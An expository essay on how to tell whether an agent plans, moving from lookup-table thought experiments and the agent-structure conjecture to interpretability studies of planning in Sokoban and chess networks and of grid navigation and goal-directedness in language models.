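Such an accident is practically impossible. If somebody filled the grid table at random, the chance of matching C in every row would be 1 in a number with about 2 × 10¹⁷ digits. Anyone who found a complete and correct table could therefore be sure that some process had chosen the moves because of their results. A learner with no world model could have done this without planning, by trying every move in every situation and keeping the one that led to the food soonest, breaking ties in C's order. Each row would then record the move that had worked best when tried, and no prediction would have been needed.

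How the rows were filled matters if the observer wants to know where the agent's good moves came from. To predict whether the agent will cope when diagonal moves become possible, the observer needs to know how it chooses moves now, which is only by looking them up.

### What finite experiments leave open

The table shows that two systems can behave exactly alike but use different processes. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, instead proved a result about systems whose behaviour does differ, though the experimenter may not have seen the difference yet.

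Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, such a machine receives an input, changes state and gives an output. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results in that experiment but would give different results in some other experiment.

Suppose an agent on the grid counts its moves, copies C for the first thousand, and then returns "right" every time. No experiment that stops after a thousand moves can distinguish it from C. The same is true of an experiment of any fixed length, because another agent could copy C for longer before switching.

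A limit on the number of states changes this. A state here is a difference in what the machine retains from the past. C retains nothing from one move to the next, so it has a single state. The counting agent has 1,001, one for each count from 0 to 999 and one for afterwards. It follows from Moore's work that if two machines with n₁ and n₂ states ever respond differently, some sequence of at most

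n₁ + n₂ − 1

inputs will reveal it. For C and the counting agent, this comes to 1,001, and the 1,001st move is indeed the first that can differ. An experimenter who knew a limit on the number of states, and could restart the agent as often as necessary, could try every sequence up to the required length and be certain that no difference remained. This is still hopeless in practice, because every input in the sequence could be any of 3.3 × 10¹⁷ situations.

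The limit still doesn't separate C from its table. Neither agent retains anything between moves, so in Moore's terms they are the same one-state machine. To separate them, the observer has to limit either the length of the agent's program, including its data, or the memory it uses while choosing a move.

### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent-like structure?

A group of researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, has asked whether conditions of this kind could make behaviour informative after all. Their idea, which Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls a "pre-formal conjecture", is that a system that behaves like an agent probably also has the structure of one. By structure, they usually mean a world model, a way of searching for actions, and something that ranks the outcomes, which roughly describes C.

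*Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which have different structures but always produce the same sorted list. Length and running time are properties of the algorithm, not of the function it computes.

Dovetail traces the question within the field to a short post Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2019. Garrabrant didn't think a giant lookup table directly refuted the conjecture. His version allows the agent-like structure to be in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought the program to the observer's attention. A table copied from C therefore fits the conjecture, because C is part of the table's history.

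It is hard to decide what counts as structure in a history. If trial and error counts as a search, and the world in which the trials take place counts as a world model, then the table that the patient learner filled in also fits the conjecture. But then an observer can learn little from the conjecture about the system in front of them.

John Wentworth offered a prize for progress on a version about the system itself. Commenters on his post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), summarise it as the conjecture that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process. One of them, Alex Flint, suggested several possible exceptions. Neither of these plans anything, but a virus can make people cough all over the world, and a script that exploits a security flaw can take over thousands of computers.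 Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that the script succeeds only until somebody repairs the flaw, whereas a planner could look for another one. Wentworth explained that he had meant robust steering, which excludes systems that succeed only in very specific conditions.

Requiring robustness rules out the script, but it makes the conjecture harder to test, because someone has to specify how many kinds of interference the system must withstand. Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on the post, described a thermostat that keeps a room warm even when a hostile civilisation tries to cool it. Passing such a test would be impressive evidence of planning, but hardly any real system would pass.

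Flint also described a system whose parts would be hard to identify. In this example, an agent on the grid isn't sure where the walls are. It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly guesses a layout. After each guess, it adjusts the plan slightly towards what would work in that layout, adjusting more when the guess fits its sensor data better, and then discards the guess. After enough rounds, Flint argues, it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first worked out the probability of every layout. But its memory would never contain its overall beliefs about the walls.

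This agent predicts and compares, so it plans, but an inspector who looked only for a stored map would miss the planning. Flint suspects that modelling and planning could become even more entangled, and thinks it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient agents keep them separate.

### Altair's filter

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, turns the question into a filter. The filter starts with a large collection of policies, including planners, simple rules and lookup tables, and runs each one in many environments for t steps. It then discards every policy that performs too badly or takes too long to write down:

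survivors(t, r, n) = {π : performance(π, t) ≥ r and length(π) ≤ n}

Here π is a policy, r is the lowest acceptable performance and n is the greatest acceptable length. The researcher has to set n high enough for at least one real agent to fit, or there may be no good policies left.

Each condition rules out a different kind of policy that doesn't plan. On the grid, simple rules such as A and B are short but perform badly when walls are in the way, while the complete table performs perfectly but is far too long. If n were a million bits, a table without clever compression could cover at most 500,000 of the 3.3 × 10¹⁷ situations. A shorter policy with the same behaviour has to use some regularity in the moves, and Altair expects that regularity to give the policy its structure.

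The environments must also vary enough. Altair points out that if they were all mazes without loops, a wall-follower would get through the filter. Altair is also inclined to give more weight to environments with short descriptions. On the grid, layouts with few walls have the shortest descriptions, and B often does as well as C in them. With that weighting, B might survive unless the required performance were close to perfect.

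The theorem that Altair hopes for would give every surviving policy a minimum amount of agent structure:

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

In this formula, struct(π) is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a lookup table. δ is how far the policy may fall short of the best possible performance. Ideally, ε would shrink towards 0 as the policies ran for longer and δ got smaller. Someone who knew a system's length, running time and performance could then calculate how much agent structure it must have, without looking inside it.

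So far this is only the outline of a theorem. Nobody has said how to measure struct, the most important quantity, and the performance measure and the collection of environments are also unsettled. Altair accepts that a family of policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally interesting.

One program on the grid suggests that the two conditions aren't enough. When it starts, it runs C's search for every situation and stores the results in a complete table. From then on it only looks up its moves. Its code is a few lines longer than C's, because it generates the table instead of containing it from the start.

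| Policy | Short enough? | Performs well enough? | Searches before each move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | no, stops at walls | no |
| D, the wall-follower | yes | no, takes long detours | no |
| C's table, written out in full | no | yes | no |
| Program that fills the table once | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |

The program passes the filter, but it plans only once, before it encounters any situation. A defender of the conjecture could reasonably say that its code still contains a world model and a search, so it has agent structure. In that case, the theorem would show that planning appears somewhere in the program, not that the agent plans when it acts. A limit on working memory would exclude the program, which needs 83 petabytes once it is running, but a limit on time per move would not, because looking up a row is quick.

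Dovetail cares about the answer because it considers AI systems with agent structure more dangerous than others. It argues that if the conjecture is false, systems could perform reliably in many environments without that structure, and would therefore be less dangerous. But a table copied from a dangerous planner would make the same harmful moves in every situation it covered, so it would be no safer there. The structure matters for situations that nobody has tested. *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't extend to others, but that agent-like structure would make it do so.

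### A hierarchy of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks for a condition inside the system that an observer could measure. It begins from the same worry as Block, that outward behaviour can be a poor guide to the mechanism behind it. The paper sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into a response R:

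```
Class I:    R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + noise
Class II:   R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise
Class III:  R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + noise,   where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))
```

A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input, so an observer who knew the scale α could recover the input from the response, apart from the noise. A Class II system transforms its input irreversibly and may have a memory, but its rule T stays the same. In a Class III system, the rule changes after each response, as given by G. The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent.

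The researchers simulated one device from each class. The first was a switch that scaled its input by one of two amounts. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The third was a memristor with added controls that slowly adjusted its sensitivity based on its recent activity. They fed each device a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured how strongly the output followed the input. The ordinary memristor's response settled at a constant strength, while the adaptive memristor's response grew as the frequency rose. The researchers took this growth as a sign that the adaptive device's rule was changing.

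These measurements use only inputs and outputs, so the paper's objection to behavioural evidence applies to them too. Suppose somebody stored the adaptive memristor's output for every possible history of inputs, with the values rounded slightly to keep the list finite. A device that looked up these outputs would produce the same rising curve without adapting.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how an observer describes a system. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes, but the equations that govern the change stay the same. If the observer counts the sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the device has a changing memory and a fixed rule, which puts it in Class II. An observer can move any Class III system down to Class II in this way, by treating T as part of the memory and G as part of the fixed rule. The paper rejects the idea that agency depends on the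 observer's frame of reference, but its classes seem to depend on one.

The hierarchy fails as a test for planning. C plans but doesn't reach Class III. F adapts by trial and error, without planning, yet it would reach Class III if an observer treated its current direction as a rule that it revises after each result.

The paper lists recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, as examples of Class III. This is plausible during training, because training changes the network's weights. After training, the weights usually stay fixed and only the carried information changes. Whether the network belongs in Class II or Class III then depends on whether the observer calls that information a memory or a rule, and neither label shows whether the network uses it to plan.

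## Looking for plans inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

Researchers can record every number inside a neural network while it chooses a move, then change some of them and see whether the choice changes. The numbers have no labels, so researchers still have to work out which, if any, amount to a plan. Sokoban and chess suit this work because a good move often depends on what happens several moves later.

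### Why Sokoban needs foresight

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't be moved out, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it.

A rule like B's, which always heads straight for the goal, can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Suppose a corridor has one entrance, with a target on the entrance square and a box and another target at the far end. A second box stands just outside the entrance. Pushing this second box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the player can never reach the box inside. The player has to push the second box out of the way first, which looks like a wasted move unless one considers the moves that follow.

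### Signs of planning in the network's play

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called DRC on Sokoban. In each layer, DRC keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them mainly from the neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run called a tick.

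DRC learned by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in world model or search procedure. "Model-free" describes only the training, so the trained network could still choose its moves by working out where they lead.

Guez and colleagues took what they called "a behaviourist approach" and looked for three signs of planning: coping with new layouts, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time. They wondered whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and preferred a definition that didn't depend on the network's inner workings. Block would have objected, because he denied that his conversation machine was intelligent on the basis of how it produced its replies.

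DRC showed all three signs. It solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, a network with a built-in component for simulating the future. After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. To test whether extra time helped, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

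Thinking time is a clever behavioural test because the puzzle stays the same while the agent waits. Neither B nor the lookup table would gain anything from it. But a system can use the time for something other than planning. The rule that fills in dead ends, for example, needs several passes over a maze. If it could make only one pass per move, it would do better after a wait, although it never predicts the result of a move. So an improvement shows that the system computes in stages, but not what it computes. A planner can also fail the test. C would not improve, because it already finishes its search before every move.

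The result also depends on how long the network has trained when it is tested. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve more of those without waiting.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) made the test more specific by using levels with a corridor like the one above. The DRC agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long and three steps when it was 14. We'd expect this if a search worked back from the far end. But the dead-end rule would also take longer in a longer corridor, so the researchers needed to look inside the network.

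### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their agent on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes, and it solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that any plan would be laid out square by square, so they asked two questions about each square. Will the agent step onto it again, and if so from which direction? Will the agent push a box off it again, and if so in which direction? Each question has five possible answers, "never" and the four directions.

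They then trained activation probes to answer these questions from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square. If g is the list of those numbers and w_k is a list of 32 weights for answer k, the activation probe computes

score_k = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The correct answers came from what the agent went on to do. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the raw contents of the board.

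The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a classifier could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is high only if the classifier finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and rarely gives it elsewhere. The table shows their scores averaged over the five answers.

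| What the classifier reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's second layer, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Network's second layer, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the scores for the raw board but hardly changes the scores for the network. The network's activity at a single square therefore carries most of the information about what will happen there.

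The researchers drew the decoded answers as arrows on the board and watched the routes form. The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing the box there would have cut the agent off from another box, and over the next few ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it would do.

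The researchers also changed the walls during a run. When they added a wall, the arrows went round it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to that route in three of five examples. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Someone who used only the shortcut test might have attributed the two failures to habit, even though the network had formed its routes in the same way as before. These examples were selected from levels built to make the routes easy to see, so they show that the network can change its route during a run but not how often it does so.

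### Rewriting the plan

A network may contain information about its future moves without using it. Suppose we add C's search to B and store the resulting route, but B's old rule still determines every move. On the open grid, an activation probe could recover the agent's whole path from the stored route. But changing that route wouldn't affect the agent's moves, because B's rule never uses it.

This agent would be exposed by an intervention, which means changing the information and watching the behaviour. But an intervention can't show where the route came from. If an agent replays a memorised list of moves, editing the list changes what it does, even though it never predicted where the moves would lead.

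| Agent | Stored information predicts the moves | Editing it changes the moves | It comes from predicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with C's unused search | yes, on the open grid | no | yes |
| Replays a memorised route | yes | yes | no |
| C, with its stored counts | yes | yes | yes |

To show that a system plans, researchers therefore need to decode a plan, change it, and find out how the system forms it. Bush and colleagues did all three, though their evidence on how the plan forms is mostly descriptive.

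For the interventions, they reused the weights of the activation probes. To write answer k into a square, they added its weights to the network's numbers there:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the activation probe's score for answer k by w_k · w_k, so a changed arrow on that square proves little. Changes in the agent's behaviour and in the arrows on unedited squares are better evidence.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers then changed the network's activations to encode "never" at the squares of the short option and a direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated the experiment using random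 vectors of about the same size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits also worked fairly often, and their success varied widely, so some of the effect may come just from disturbing the network. But the gap between the two kinds of edit is large, especially in the third layer. In the examples shown, the arrows also moved to the long route.

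Writing "never" on the short path could work like a wall across it. When Bush and colleagues left that part out, the interventions worked less well, but the drop was much smaller for the boxes than for the agent's own path. The box results are therefore the better evidence that the arrows themselves steer behaviour.

Another experiment links the plan to thinking time. The researchers made 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without waiting. They then edited the network to represent that the agent would step into the corridor, or that it would push the box aside, and the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. I think this is the strongest evidence for planning, because the edit supplied a conclusion that the agent would otherwise have needed extra time to reach.

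The same levels show that how well information can be decoded from a layer is a poor guide to whether the network uses it there. Future box pushes could be decoded most accurately from the second layer, but in these levels, editing that layer's representation of them worked no better than adding random numbers.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network forms its routes. They could read the plan without activation probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and many of the channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

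In an idealised example of how a route forms, a box is at (1,3) and its target is at (3,1). The network marks "down" on the box's square and "right" at (2,1), because a push to the right from there would put the box on the target. Its weights then extend the route from both ends, adding "down" at (1,2) and "right" at (1,1). The two parts now form a complete route of two pushes down and two to the right.

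The weights that extend the route encode where a box ends up after a push, so they form part of a world model. The network itself uses this information to build its route, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns information that somebody could extract from a policy. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

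To test whether the channels matter, the researchers erased what each one carried over from the previous step but still let it respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels does not fully explain the difference.

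They also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels, compared with 82.5% for activation probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that activation probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also give weight to channels that just happen to vary with the plan. This conclusion is too strong for the boxes, where the activation probes did almost as well.

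Like C's search, this process spreads outwards from the goal, but the route channels don't represent length. The network favours short routes because they usually join up first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Someone who watched only ordinary games might wrongly conclude that the network compares route lengths.

Understanding the mechanism also helped improve the agent. It had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

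Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as an example of a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Whether it qualifies depends on how much reasoning the term requires. It does plan in the sense used here, since it predicts where pushes lead and chooses between the resulting routes. But its method is closely fitted to Sokoban, where boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The researchers' account is also incomplete, because they could not interpret 21 of the channels. They did find the same kinds of weights in four other networks that they trained separately. So people who knew what to look for found a common trace of a task in the weights of different networks, which Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier had failed to do.

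### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and proposes a move. Without the search, it still plays strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It might do this by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, or by looking ahead to what will happen after its move.

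Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the rook makes the third move. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice to move the knight to g6.

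They tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with its activity on a different input. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered position that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, substituting activity from the altered position at one square in one layer at a time.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also found the largest effect of replacing the activity on any other square, leaving out the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

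They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Switching off this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Switching off the other 4,095 connections in the same component together had a much smaller effect.

In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This accuracy shows only that the activations contain information about that move, while the patching shows that the network depends on that information.

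Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so the sample doesn't represent chess positions in general, and they claim only that look-ahead sometimes occurs. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Planning also requires comparing alternatives, not just looking ahead along one line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides partial evidence of this in Leela. It reports that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, though this varies greatly between positions.

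A network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ends up with little probability. It tests whether look-ahead fails there or works normally and is overridden by something else. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. An observer who saw only the wrong move could easily conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

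### What an inspection can miss

Researchers can miss a plan if they test for the wrong kind. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their Sokoban agent stored a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do one to ten steps later, and the probes did only slightly better than classifiers that read the raw board. If they had run only this test, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. They say the result falsifies the idea that the agent plans by listing its actions, but they tested only for lists that a linear classifier could read.

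A powerful classifier creates the opposite problem, because it may work out the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in research on Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without seeing a board. Activation probes recovered the position of every piece, but the probes were nonlinear, so they might have reconstructed the board from the list of moves. A later study recovered the board with linear probes, and editing the board encoded in the network's activations changed its predictions to match. This worked only when the researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

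The Sokoban activation probes were linear and had only 160 weights for each question, so they could hardly have solved the puzzles themselves. Being so simple, they could also miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form. Larger probes might find such a plan, but it would then be harder to tell whether the network or the probe had worked out the plan.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't plan. It would be stronger if the researchers had first used the same method to find a plan in a similar network known to have one.

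## A language model crossing a grid

The Sokoban and chess networks each learned a single game. A large language model learns mostly by predicting text, and it can cross a grid only if somebody describes the grid to it. It usually writes out reasoning before it names a move, so an observer can read that reasoning as well as watch the model's moves and record its internal activity.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, compares the moves GPT-OSS-20B makes on a grid with the model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers showed it the whole grid as rows of symbols and asked for the shortest route to the goal, one move at a time. They generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, ranging from no obstacles to a maze without loops, and ran the model ten times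 on each.

The researchers counted a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route from the model's current square. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were correct, and on the largest, 78.7%. All its moves were correct on grids without obstacles, and 66.6% were correct in the mazes. The perfect score is not evidence of planning, because B, which heads straight for the food, would also get it. In a maze without loops, only one move from each square is correct, so 66.6% is far better than guessing. But they compared the model only with a perfect planner. Testing B on the same mazes would show how much of the 66.6% a simple rule could achieve.

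### What each change rules out

Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the route longer or adds walls, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance.

Reflection and rotation can expose a lopsided habit, such as A's always going right. Swapping the start and the goal can expose an agent that has learned where goals usually are. But a comparison of averages detects such habits only if they work better on the original grids than on the changed ones. If the goal lies to the right of the start in half of the grids and to the left in the other half, reflecting the grids helps A as often as it hurts, so its average stays the same. A stricter test would be to check, for each grid, whether changing it shifts the score more than repeating runs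 on the same grid does.

The researchers then added a key to the grid. In one layout, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. In another, they removed the door, so the key was useless. The table shows how often the model picked up the key and, for comparison, what three simpler agents would do.

| Agent | Door present | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Always fetches a key | always | always |
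| Always heads straight for the goal | only if the key is in its way | only if the key is in its way |
| Fetches a key only when it needs one | always | only if the key is in its way |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% of runs | 17% of runs |

The model reached the goal in every run with the door, which rules out the agent that always heads straight for the goal. The 17% rules out a fixed rule of fetching every key. The model mostly behaved like the agent that fetches a key only when it needs one, but the useless key still attracted it. In that layout, 75% of its few wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

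Success with the door is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the model didn't have to work out the order of subgoals. Its prompt included the instruction to go to the key, pick it up and then go to the door if a door blocked its path.

In a third layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs, which suggests a bias toward the key if it would otherwise choose each route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

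### Wrong on the grid, right on the map

A wrong move can still be goal-directed if the agent is mistaken about its surroundings, as when C pushes against a wall that is missing from its map. To look for an internal map in GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. They trained an activation probe to classify a square as agent, goal, wall or open from this activity and the square's coordinates. The probe was right about 70% of the time overall, and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. A linear version was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids. The decoded maps usually marked the goal's true square but also some of its neighbours, and they showed the walls poorly. Accuracy was 75% before the model wrote its reasoning and 60% afterwards.

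The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a control. On a fairly open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a map unrelated to the model's choice would make many wrong moves look right. A useful control would be to randomly blur the real grid by the same amount and count how many wrong moves look right on the resulting map.

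The reported figures also make it possible to work out, approximately, how all the moves divide between the two maps.

| Grid | Right on both | Right only on decoded map | Right only on real grid | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 88.8% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 18.6% | 4.1% |
| 15 × 15 | 65.7% | 12.8% | 13.0% | 8.5% |

The decoded map predicts the model's moves slightly worse than the real grid does, though it should predict them better if the model were relying on it. One likely reason is that the model can refer back to the exact text of the grid while it reasons, so it may have more information than can be decoded from its activity at the end of the prompt. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for the map's imprecision by considering several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid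 did. But every extra position makes more moves count as correct, whatever the agent does.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. The best decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity after it. By then the model had usually settled on a move, so its activity would be expected to carry information about it. From activity before the reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because real routes often repeat a direction. Bush and colleagues used a stricter baseline for their Sokoban network, a classifier that read the raw board.

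### Information that the model doesn't use

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's activity controlled its moves by replacing some of it with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. They chose pairs of grids with no best move in common. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers changed the move, but only when the replacement was at the grid's symbols or just before the answer.

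The causal link between the decoded map and the model's moves remains unproven. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so the resulting change in its move is only weak evidence of an internal map. The failed interventions don't show that the map is unused either, because the layers the researchers didn't alter still carried the original information.

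*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests another source of wrong moves in the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers put the model on 5 × 5 grids where it could see only the neighbouring squares but kept a record of those it had already seen. It reached the goal in 54.57% of runs, and in 32.5% of runs it went back and forth between the same moves at least once. The researchers trained linear activation probes to rank the four moves by the distance that would remain to the goal, treating unseen squares as open. In 37.5% of the situations they examined, the model chose a worse move although the probe ranked the best one first. The reverse happened in only 0.1%.

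Arghal and colleagues explain that the model acts sensibly on a false map, whereas Luo and colleagues found cases where it had the right information and didn't act on it. An observer who saw only the wrong move could not tell which had happened. The ranking may come partly from the activation probe itself, since the researchers trained it to give correct answers. But the probe also did well where the agent needed a detour, which a simple measure of distance to the goal would get wrong.

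Luo and colleagues then tried to make the model use the information. Pushing its activity along the activation probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. They also learned a direction from how the activity naturally changed when they marked a square as blocked or free. Pushing along that direction shifted the model's preferences more reliably, especially in later layers.

### Goal-directedness relative to ability

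Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. A model that can't do a task well may still be fully goal-directed if it does the best it can. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

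so 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than acting at random.

In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. For a 10-centimetre block, a single measurement has a typical error of 1 centimetre. Averaging nine measurements reduces that to about 0.33 centimetres.

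The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres and a model's simulated towers average 17. If its actual towers average 16, it scores 0.5. A model that measures less accurately, and whose simulated towers average only 16, would score 1 for the same actual towers.

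Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before going ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results only somewhat. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

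A low score can have other causes. The model may not understand how the parts of the task fit together, in which case it has failed to plan. It may also be pursuing another goal that its developers trained into it, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A high score doesn't show that a model plans either, because a model also scores 1 if it follows a good rule as well as it can.

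### Do newer models still get lost?

Arghal and colleagues used fully visible grids partly because models did badly when squares were hidden. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls.

Other models have done much better when they had more help. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested models on partly hidden grids of 19 × 21 squares. A program gave the model its position and the goal's, and added each newly seen square to a map. GPT-5 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every attempt on all three layouts. An agent that moved at random succeeded in at most 8% of attempts.

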